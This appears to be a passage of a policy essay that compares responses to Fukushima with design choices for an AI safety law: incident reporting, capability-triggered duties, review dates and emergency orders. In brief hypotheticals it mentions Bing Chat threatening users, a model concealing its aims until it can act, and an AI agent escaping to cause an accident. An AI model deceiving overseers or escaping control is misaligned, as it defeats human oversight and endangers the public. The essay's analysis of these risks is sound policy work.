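- Institutions had learned the wrong lesson from an earlier incident.
- The officials in charge dealt with only one kind of threat.
- Decision-makers had wanted a particular outcome all along.

Six cases are too few to confirm this, and he presents the causes as hypotheses. They are useful because most research looks at only one kind of mistake. Researchers who study only missed warnings tend to recommend more warnings and faster action, which could lead to harmful overreactions.

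### What Japan knew before Fukushima

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is a better comparison than the seven cases because many governments responded to the same event. On 11 March an earthquake sent a tsunami about 13 metres high towards the plant. The water knocked out nearly all the backup power, and the fuel in three reactors melted over the next few days. More than 300,000 people had to leave the area.

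Japan had underreacted to the danger of tsunamis for years. Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) explains that the Fukushima Daiichi plant was originally designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, but the regulator did not check the analysis. Researchers had found sediment layers showing that huge tsunamis hit the region about once every thousand years. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has roughly a 4% chance of being hit by one. International guidance called for protection against events as rare as once in 10,000 years.

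In 2008, TEPCO's simulations suggested that a tsunami could raise water more than 15 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The company doubted the results and apparently never followed them up. It reported them to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. A month earlier, the regulator had let the plant's oldest reactor run for another ten years without reassessing the tsunami risk.

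The precautions could have been fairly simple, such as moving the emergency generators uphill or sealing the rooms that held them. Another Japanese plant, Tokai-2, was partway through such work when the tsunami arrived. Seawater flooded a pump pit that workers had not finished sealing, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. The other pit stayed dry, which saved the remaining two.

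European countries had strengthened their nuclear plants against extreme events after a much smaller scare in 1999, when a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France without causing a serious accident. Few people outside the industry remember Blayais, so lists of famous disasters tend to omit it. The case shows that regulators can learn from a near miss without public panic.

At least one of Meyer's causes seems to have applied in Japan. The nuclear industry concentrated on earthquakes and neglected other hazards, and officials were reluctant to listen to experts from outside their field. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the regulator was not independent of the industry, and that many people in the industry thought a severe accident was impossible. It also warns against hindsight, because although better methods might have predicted the tsunami, it was hard to tell which geological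 studies were important, and the earthquake was far stronger than seismologists expected.

### One accident, different responses

After the accident, countries around the world reviewed the safety of their reactors and generally tightened their requirements, but their policies on nuclear power diverged. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) found that some decided to close their plants, or to close them sooner than planned, while others kept expanding nuclear power.

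Germany chose to abandon nuclear power, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had planned to keep the plants open, but in 2011 it shut roughly half the capacity and set 2022 as the deadline for closing the rest. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, the only politicians who opposed the plan wanted to close the plants faster.

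French President Nicolas Sarkozy promised to review every plant but called abandoning nuclear power "out of the question", as PBS's *Did Fukushima Quash the Global “Nuclear Renaissance”?* reports. The French regulator published its findings that December as part of European "stress tests" of whether reactors could withstand events such as earthquakes, floods and a loss of power. Britain also ordered a prompt safety review and kept its plans for new reactors. *Climate policies after Fukushima*, which compares Britain with Germany and Japan, describes the British debate as muted, with essentially no change in energy policy.

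All three European governments saw the same accident, but only Germany's decided to close its plants. The most likely explanation is the countries' earlier history. Uekoetter (2012) argues that Germany's nuclear industry had been in decline for more than three decades before Fukushima. A strong protest movement had existed since the 1970s and had helped found the Green party, and many Germans remembered their fear after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power.

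Most of the support for Germany's nuclear exit was probably sincere rather than the result of a reputational cascade. Politicians were nearly unanimous after the Fukushima accident, as one would expect if doubters were afraid to speak, but 81% of Germans still supported the exit in a 2015 survey, four years later.

The comparison shows that disasters of the same size don't always produce the same response, but it doesn't show which difference between the countries mattered most. France relied far more on nuclear power than Germany did, had a weaker anti-nuclear movement and sold reactors abroad. Researchers cannot separate these factors with only a few countries to compare. Fukushima still mattered, even given Germany's history. Merkel had intended to keep the reactors running, so the accident almost certainly brought the closures forward, and may have decided whether some of them happened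 at all.

### Deaths from closing reactors

Most research on Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants finds that it caused deaths. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. As Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* (2022), the researchers trained a computer model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each German power station would produce every hour, given demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the grid. They then compared what happened with what the model predicted would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An earlier version of the study estimated 1,100 extra deaths a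 year, according to Grist.

Ramana and Delumeau (2020) dispute the common claim that the nuclear exit made Germany burn more coal. Electricity from coal rose from 272 terawatt-hours in 2011 to 299 in 2013, but it fell to 241 in 2018, while wind, solar and biomass grew greatly. These figures are compatible with the estimate of extra deaths, because coal use would have fallen faster if the new wind and solar plants had replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

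Their more important argument is that the 2002 exit law led Germany to build so much renewable power. If that is right, Germany would have built fewer wind farms had it kept its reactors, and a model that assumes otherwise overstates the cost of closing the reactors. Deschenes says the results hold even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. Germany had also begun to guarantee generous prices for renewable electricity in 2000, so the timing alone cannot show whether the exit law caused the growth.

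Two other estimates show how much the result depends on what is assumed to have happened without the phase-out. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the exit. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, puts the figures at 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes. Both imply a similar death rate from the pollution, about 25 deaths per million tonnes. The gap comes mainly from how much fossil fuel they assume the reactors would have replaced, and only a little from the slightly longer period WePlanet covers.

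These death counts leave out the benefit of avoiding a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit was worth it. A rough calculation supports them. By 2012, reactors worldwide had suffered about one major release of radiation for every 7,500 years of reactor operation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Ten reactors would therefore have one about every 750 years. At that rate, preventing an accident is worth €3 billion a year only if it would cost at least €2.25 trillion. The Fukushima cleanup was expected to cost tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

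Someone who thought an accident would cost €500 billion would have to give that harm four and a half times its monetary weight to justify even the lowest estimate of the exit's cost. Someone might do so, because an accident can make a whole region uninhabitable and frighten millions of people. But two accidents are too few to give a good estimate of how often accidents happen, and the calculation leaves out the cost of storing nuclear waste. Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that the comparison with coal was too narrow. He thought the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels.

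Japan closed most of its reactors too and replaced them mainly with imported coal and gas, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020), in a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that the higher prices caused deaths because people used less heating in cold weather. The economists compared deaths across regions where prices had risen by different amounts. If the rest of the country responded like the places they studied, the higher prices probably killed more people in four years than the accident did.

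That comparison depends on which deaths count as caused by the accident. Neidell and colleagues included a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation, about 1,360 in all. Because the evacuation was a response to the accident, some of the evacuation deaths might instead count as deaths from excessive caution. Their result does not show that Japan should have kept every reactor running in 2011. Regulators had just learned that a plant they had approved a month earlier could not survive a foreseeable tsunami, so they had good reason to check the others. The case against the closures is stronger the longer a reactor stayed shut after engineers could have made it safe.

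Germany's exit from nuclear power has lasted despite its cost. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The decision is now very hard to reverse, whereas France and Britain can repeat their safety tests and tighten or relax the requirements. South Korea also announced a phase-out, but put it on hold over energy security concerns while most of its reactors were still running.

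## Design choices for an AI safety law

Germany's nuclear exit is a poor model for AI law because it is so hard to reverse, and a new test can change estimates of AI risk within months. An AI law has to stay in force when public concern fades and still change with the evidence.

### How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments make major policy commitments. They also wanted policy to generate evidence, and called for a registry, testing and incident reports.

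Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for delay. A cancer doctor used similar language in 1965 when he urged Congress not to act on tobacco without firmer evidence. A high standard also favours risks that are easy to measure, and AI companies control much of the data. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Casper and his co-authors add that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the 2024 article did not list. These ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it.

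The two sides are closer than this suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how developers work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing the first kind, but think it is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner. Bommasani's high standard applies only to heavy commitments, which don't include a duty to report incidents. The two sides mainly disagree about measures in between, such as an outside audit that a company must pass before release. Such an audit is formally a rule about how a company works, but a slow one can cost the company as much as a temporary ban.

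Take again the accident that would cost $50 billion, and a rule that would prevent it for $300 million a year. Suppose the yearly chance of the accident is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, so the rule would save an expected $500 million a year, a net gain of $200 million. If lawmakers knew which figure was right, they would keep the rule only in the dangerous case, where it gains $650 million, and their average gain would be $325 million. Finding out is therefore worth up to $125 million a year. But waiting to adopt the rule until they found out would cost an average of $200 million a year, so they should adopt it and pay for the evidence at the same time. If the average chance were below 0.6%, the rule would cost more than it saved, and they should pay only for the evidence.

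Lawmakers can draw on evidence other than observed harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after his veto, also counts simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave, and experience with older technologies as evidence. It warns that early design choices can persist after their risks become clear, as they did on the internet.

### Incident reports and a separate investigator

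In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. This separation lets the board criticise the regulator, which an agency investigating itself might hesitate to do.

The crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 shows the advantage of finding the cause of a disaster before changing the rules. The White House rushed out measures against terrorism while the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. After four years, the board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, probably because of an electrical fault, a danger the terrorism measures did not address. In 2008, twelve years after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered changes to make such tanks less flammable.

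Pilots can also report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and those who do usually avoid a penalty if they broke a rule by accident. AI has no widely used equivalent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The EU and California define a reportable incident mainly by actual harm, and New York has adopted California's definition. Regulators may therefore never hear of an escape that did no damage, even though it could be the best warning they get.

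Companies also miss many of their own failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from a public database and found that journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had discovered 95% of them. Of the incidents serious enough to need a formal report under the EU's AI Act, 83% showed no sign of one. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because faults that companies find and fix quietly don't appear in a public database, and the EU reporting duties had not yet taken effect.

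Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected on their own met the EU's monitoring standard at least partly, compared with 5.3% of other incidents. This comparison is nearly circular, because they judged whether a company had been monitoring partly by how the incident came to light. A study cited by Sidhu and colleagues provides better evidence. It found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in AI cloud services. An investigator should therefore accept reports from victims and employees as well as developers.

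A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help someone sue them. They conclude that the law must require companies to keep records, since otherwise only careful companies create evidence against themselves. An AI law could also copy a rule used for aviation accidents. American courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, though the parties can still prove the facts in other ways. Such a rule would make some victims' cases harder to prove.

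### Duties that depend on what a model can do

A law can specify in advance what a developer must do if tests show that its model has a certain ability. For example, a developer whose model can break into a well-defended company network without help might have to isolate the model from the internet during testing and protect it against theft. This guards against both panic and complacency because the duty depends on test results rather than news coverage.

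Starting a legal duty only when AI gains a particular ability also lets people agree on a law without agreeing on whether that will happen. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas hoped it would unite researchers worried about present harms with those worried about much more powerful systems. It could also unite an alarmed legislator with a sceptical one, because the duty never begins if the sceptic is right and the ability never appears.

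The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests suggest that governments can detect a sudden jump in at least one dangerous ability. There is much less evidence that the duties such a jump would trigger work, because companies have mostly written their own. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was over an ambiguous condition in the company's framework, so a statute would need to define more precisely when its duties apply.

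A precise trigger can still rely on a test that measures the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that many tests meant to measure a model's safety mostly reflected its general ability. A developer could also avoid a trigger by testing an early version, or by giving the model poor tools and too little time. An independent tester should try to get the model's best performance, and repeat the test after each major improvement. Even then, the list of triggers will cover only dangers someone thought of.

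### Thresholds that an agency can move

Size thresholds become outdated, as the $50 billion threshold for banks did. The legislature could set minimum duties that only another statute can remove, and let an agency adjust which developers have to do more. For example, every developer above a certain size might always have to report incidents, while the agency decided each year which of them also needed an outside audit.

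Casper and colleagues defend using computing power as a rough way to decide who must register or keep records. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but a mistake usually means that some company does unnecessary paperwork. They think heavier restrictions require carefully comparing costs and benefits.

An agency that can correct a threshold can also weaken it, as the Federal Reserve did for banks after 2018. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how this can happen through information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. The floor limits the damage, because the agency could exempt a company from audits but not from reporting. Officials might also overreact to a scare by extending expensive duties to every start-up, so the law should require them to publish an estimate of the costs and benefits first.

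### Review dates and expiry dates

Roberta Romano wants crisis laws to expire unless legislators renew them, while John Coffee fears that industry would block the renewal. Research on how long programmes survive gives Coffee some support. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies why some reforms last, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that programmes are most vulnerable in their first ten years. In one study, about 1% were terminated each year during that period, and 4 to 5% were either terminated or substantially changed.

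Patashnik would put short expiry dates only on programmes whose beneficiaries will fight to keep them. If Congress gave pensioners dental care for a few years, he thinks even opponents of the benefit would find it hard to let it lapse. He would make programmes with scattered or weakly organised beneficiaries permanent, or have them last at least ten years. His advice concerns social programmes, but an AI safety law fits the second group well, because nobody knows whether the law prevented an accident that would have killed them.

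Expiry dates can also protect a reform. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it set a date for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had shielded them from competition. After that, restoring the old system would have required a new law. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, by Patashnik and Zelizer, cites this as a reform that lasted because it removed the institution its opponents relied on.

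If legislators do nothing, the law's default takes effect, and whoever prefers it wins. Different parts of the law can have different defaults. Reporting duties could continue indefinitely, because they cost little and produce the evidence for every other decision. Emergency orders could expire. Expensive safety duties could stay in force, with a compulsory review and vote every few years, which is the compromise between Romano's plan and Coffee's. Legislators might still vote without reading the review, and lobbyists would know the date well in advance.

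### Emergency powers

Without the power to stop a dangerous model temporarily, officials might have to choose between doing nothing and asking a frightened legislature for a hasty, permanent ban. The FRONTIER Act's first orders would lapse within 45 days, which would give officials time to investigate.

No government has yet used a power quite like this on a frontier model, and the evidence from other emergencies is discouraging. A 1976 American law makes national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later. Congress can end an emergency but usually needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

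An expiry date on an official's power is a weak protection if the same official can renew it. A court or the legislature should have to approve each renewal, based on evidence gathered since the last one. But when renewal is harder, a company involved in a complex incident could hand over its records slowly and wait for the order to lapse. The law should therefore extend the deadline for as long as the company withholds information.

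### Funding that does not follow the news

Opponents can weaken a law without repealing it by underfunding the agency that enforces it. After Dodd-Frank, Republicans in Congress refused to give regulators much more money for their new work, a strategy that Patashnik and Zelizer call largely invisible to the public. Legislators can avoid this by giving an agency its own source of income, as they did for the board that oversees auditors.

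Independent funding protects an agency from neglect, but not from a government determined to weaken it. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to protect borrowers and other customers, and funded it through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations. The Supreme Court upheld this funding in 2024, but the next year the bureau's acting director declined to request any money for a quarter, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by nearly half.

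If three or four companies paid most of the agency's budget through a levy on developers, officials might worry about one of them shrinking or leaving the country. The statute should fix the levy formula so that the agency never has to negotiate its income with the companies it regulates. A reserve worth a year or two of spending would also help.

### Kuran and Sunstein's circuit breakers

Kuran and Sunstein proposed broader reforms, which they compared to circuit breakers, to slow a cascade before it produced a bad law:

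- Outside scientists would check the evidence behind a proposed regulation.
- Agencies would estimate its costs and benefits, including any new dangers it might create.
- A public website would give the probability of many different risks and explain where scientists disagree.
- A committee in Congress would compare risks across the whole government, with power over both laws and budgets.
- The White House office that reviews regulations would set priorities and investigate frightening claims.

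Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the American government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by spending its money differently. The website would also counter reputational cascades by publishing anonymous surveys next to ones in which people gave their opinions openly. A gap between the two would show people that others privately shared their doubts.

These reforms would help less with frontier AI than with apples or aircraft. A cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for an AI catastrophe. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that experts tend to be more overconfident than laypeople in fields where prediction is especially hard. They add that scientists may be afraid to contradict a popular belief, so they suggest letting reviewers stay anonymous.

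Their own test cases also show how a calm review can go wrong. They thought a risk committee might have restricted Superfund because spending billions of dollars on waste sites looked indefensible. The best evidence linking cleanups to fewer birth defects came three decades after the law passed. The committee might still have been right about the cost, but it would have decided without knowing one of the main benefits.

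They also cautiously favoured the laws in twelve states that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products, but warned that such laws could silence people who know of real dangers. An AI version seems a bad idea because outsiders discover many incidents, and the threat of a lawsuit could keep them from speaking up.

#### Does insulation weaken democratic control?

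A body that can resist public panic can also ignore what the public wants. Sunstein and Kahan's dispute was partly about this problem. Kuran and Sunstein reply that democracies already slow themselves down, for example by requiring two chambers to pass a bill, and that such limits help voters get what they would want on reflection. They would let elected politicians depart from the experts' ranking of risks when choosing a policy.

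Insulation from politics can also provoke the backlash it is meant to prevent. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, created a board to control the cost of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The government had to carry out the board's proposals unless Congress passed an alternative. Critics called it a "rationing board", although it had no power to change patients' benefits. Congress abolished the board in 2018, before anyone had been appointed to it.

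That board could have made decisions that voters never approved. An investigator or a tester has less power and needs less democratic control, because it only establishes what happened or what a model can do. It makes sense to protect those jobs from political pressure and let elected politicians, or officials they can remove, decide how much to give up for safety. Whoever chooses the tests still influences that decision, so the tester should publish its methods where this would not help attackers and let a legislative committee see the rest.

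### Giving a law lasting supporters

None of these instruments will survive for long if nobody defends them. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, argues that lasting reforms break up the arrangements that supported the old policy and create groups with a stake in the new one. Airline deregulation did both, as airlines that could not compete merged or failed and the survivors reorganised their businesses around the new rules. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but did neither of these things. Congress left its procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists gradually won new tax breaks.

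Lawmakers can see some of the risks of backlash before they pass a law. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) offers a checklist of warning signs, and Patashnik's main example is a policy with scattered beneficiaries that imposes large, immediate losses on a few groups. An AI safety law has this problem. *Countermobilization Policy Feedback and Backlash in a Polarized Age* (Patashnik, 2023) adds overreach as a cause of backlash. In the 1970s, American regulators required new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement within about a year, even though seat belts save lives.

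A law can create supporters by giving people work or protecting investments they have already made. Auditors and security firms would earn fees from it. A developer that had built secure facilities would not want rivals to save money by skipping them. Insurers might also support the law, since they lose money when accidents happen and have sometimes lobbied for stricter safety rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) proposes requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a company they own jointly. Each owner would then have a reason to check that the others were careful.

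Insurers can also make safety worse. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, notes that some insurers have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. No insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. Legislators should look for supporters who lose money from accidents, not only those who earn money from compliance, as accountants do from audits required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

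### When the first serious accident cannot be undone

Incident reporting, investigation and review work only if people can learn from an accident and do better next time. NASA could investigate and fly again after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, but people couldn't recover in this way if the first serious AI accident killed most of humanity or left an AI system in control that nobody could remove. *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded, and Casper and colleagues say this record was one reason engineers neglected warnings. Even with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time.

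Near misses are a partial answer. If there are 100 near misses for every disaster, in random order, the chance that the disaster comes first is only about 1%. But if developers notice and report just one near miss in twenty, there are five visible warnings for every disaster, and the chance that the disaster comes before any of them rises to 17%. Better reporting therefore helps even against a danger that allows no second attempt.

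Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and some disasters might have no near misses. A model that concealed its aims until it could act on them would look safe until then. To guard against that danger, a law has to rely on precautions that apply before any incident, such as duties based on what a model can do.

However, this argument has no natural limit, because if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any restriction, including ones that create serious dangers of their own. Lawmakers should at least ask for a plausible account of how the disaster would happen and which abilities it would require. They can then test for those abilities and impose the strictest duties only on models that have them. This will not satisfy people who think the tests could fail, and they have a reasonable case for stopping development earlier.

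### A short statute and three tests

These instruments could fit into a statute of six clauses:

1. Developers of models above a fixed size report serious incidents and near misses within 72 hours. An independent investigator publishes the causes but cannot make rules.
2. If an independent tester finds a listed dangerous ability, the developer must meet containment and security standards.
3. An agency can change every year which other developers need testing. It cannot exempt anyone from clause 1.
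4. Every three years an expert panel reviews the law, and the legislature must vote on its advice. If the vote fails, the law continues unchanged.
5. The agency can suspend work on a model for 45 days if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Only a court can extend the order, on new evidence.
6. A levy on developers pays for all this, under a formula in the statute.

| Clause | Error it guards against | How someone could game it |
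|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Mistaking a lack of news for safety | Developers classify escapes as routine test failures |
| Duties tied to abilities | Letting headlines decide when rules apply | Developers submit a weakened model for testing |
| Adjustable coverage | Leaving an outdated threshold in place | Lobbyists overwhelm officials with technical objections |
| Compulsory review | Forgetting the law, or never correcting it | Companies get friendly experts onto the panel |
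| Emergency orders | A permanent ban passed in a panic | Officials exaggerate a risk, or developers stall |
| Levy | Budget cuts once attention moves on | A hostile agency head leaves the money unspent |

Suppose that, for the $50 billion accident, the containment standards cost $270 million a year and remove three-quarters of the danger, and the law's other clauses cost $30 million a year. If the true chance of the accident without the law is 1% a year, the law prevents an average of $375 million in damage a year at a cost of $300 million. Bad decisions could easily turn that modest gain of $75 million a year into a loss.

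#### A major incident next month

Suppose the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and two weeks later an AI agent escapes and causes a $50 billion accident before any containment duty has begun. Officials had thought the yearly chance of such an accident was equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The accident should raise their average estimate to about 4.3%, which makes the expected loss $2.2 billion a year. Legislators propose a ban on training frontier models, which would remove the danger entirely but cost $2 billion a year.

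On the new estimate, the ban would gain less than $200 million a year, while the statute would gain about $1.3 billion. If the true chance was 1% all along, the ban would lose $1.5 billion a year and the statute would still gain $75 million. The emergency order gives the investigator 45 days to find out how the agent escaped before legislators have to choose. If the containment standards do not cover the cause, the calculation changes and a stricter law may be right.

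The order itself could be an overreaction. At 4.3% a year, the expected loss over 45 days is about $267 million, so a pause is worth at most $6 million a day. It would be worth far more if the agent were still running. An official who fears blame will be tempted to claim that the agent is still running, so the court should see the evidence before extending the order.

#### Two quiet years of lobbying

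Now suppose there is no accident, and by the end of 2028 most legislators think the yearly chance of one is 0.1%. At that figure, the law prevents less than $40 million in expected losses a year and costs $300 million, so developers ask for its repeal. If the true chance is still 1%, repeal would save $300 million a year but add $375 million a year in expected losses.

Two years of near-miss reports can provide much better evidence about which figure is right than two years without a disaster, which would be almost no evidence either way. If there are 100 near misses for each disaster, there should be about one near miss a year if the annual chance of disaster is 1%, and one every ten years if it is 0.1%. Suppose the review panel starts out thinking the two figures equally likely. If it sees two near misses in two years, its confidence in the higher figure should rise to 94%. If it sees none,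 its confidence should fall to 14%, and it should side with the developers and recommend lighter duties.

Companies could exploit this by not reporting. If they reported only one near miss in twenty, an empty record should lower the panel's confidence only from 50% to 48%. A panel that assumed full reporting would wrongly conclude that the danger had almost gone. The investigator therefore needs to inspect companies' logs and hear from employees and victims, and the levy has to keep funding those inspections even when nobody is interested in AI safety. The compulsory vote also gives lobbyists a date to prepare for, but if they only block the panel's advice, the law stays as it is.

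#### A shocking incident that has nothing to do with frontier models

In the last test, a driverless delivery van running a small, specialised model kills several children. The chance of the $50 billion accident has not changed, but people now put it at 5% because they think of the van whenever they hear about AI. A bill would apply the containment standards to 200 small developers, costing each $5 million a year. The total of $1 billion a year would do nothing to prevent the $50 billion accident, because none of these developers' models could cause it.

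The statute gives officials no reason to do this. The van's model has none of the listed abilities, and it poses no imminent catastrophe that would allow an emergency order. Road vehicle regulators can order a recall under their existing powers, and legislators can write a separate law on driverless vans if those powers are too weak. The agency could still use clause 3 to look busy by sending small developers for unnecessary tests. Requiring it to publish the expected benefit of the tests would make that harder to defend.

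Large developers could also take advantage of the scare by supporting a strict law on delivery vans in return for weaker duties on frontier models. Politicians could then present this trade as decisive action on AI. But officials should not be too quick to dismiss the accident as irrelevant to frontier models. If the small model was built from a frontier model and inherited the fault that caused the crash, much more capable systems may have the same fault, and the investigator should check them for it.
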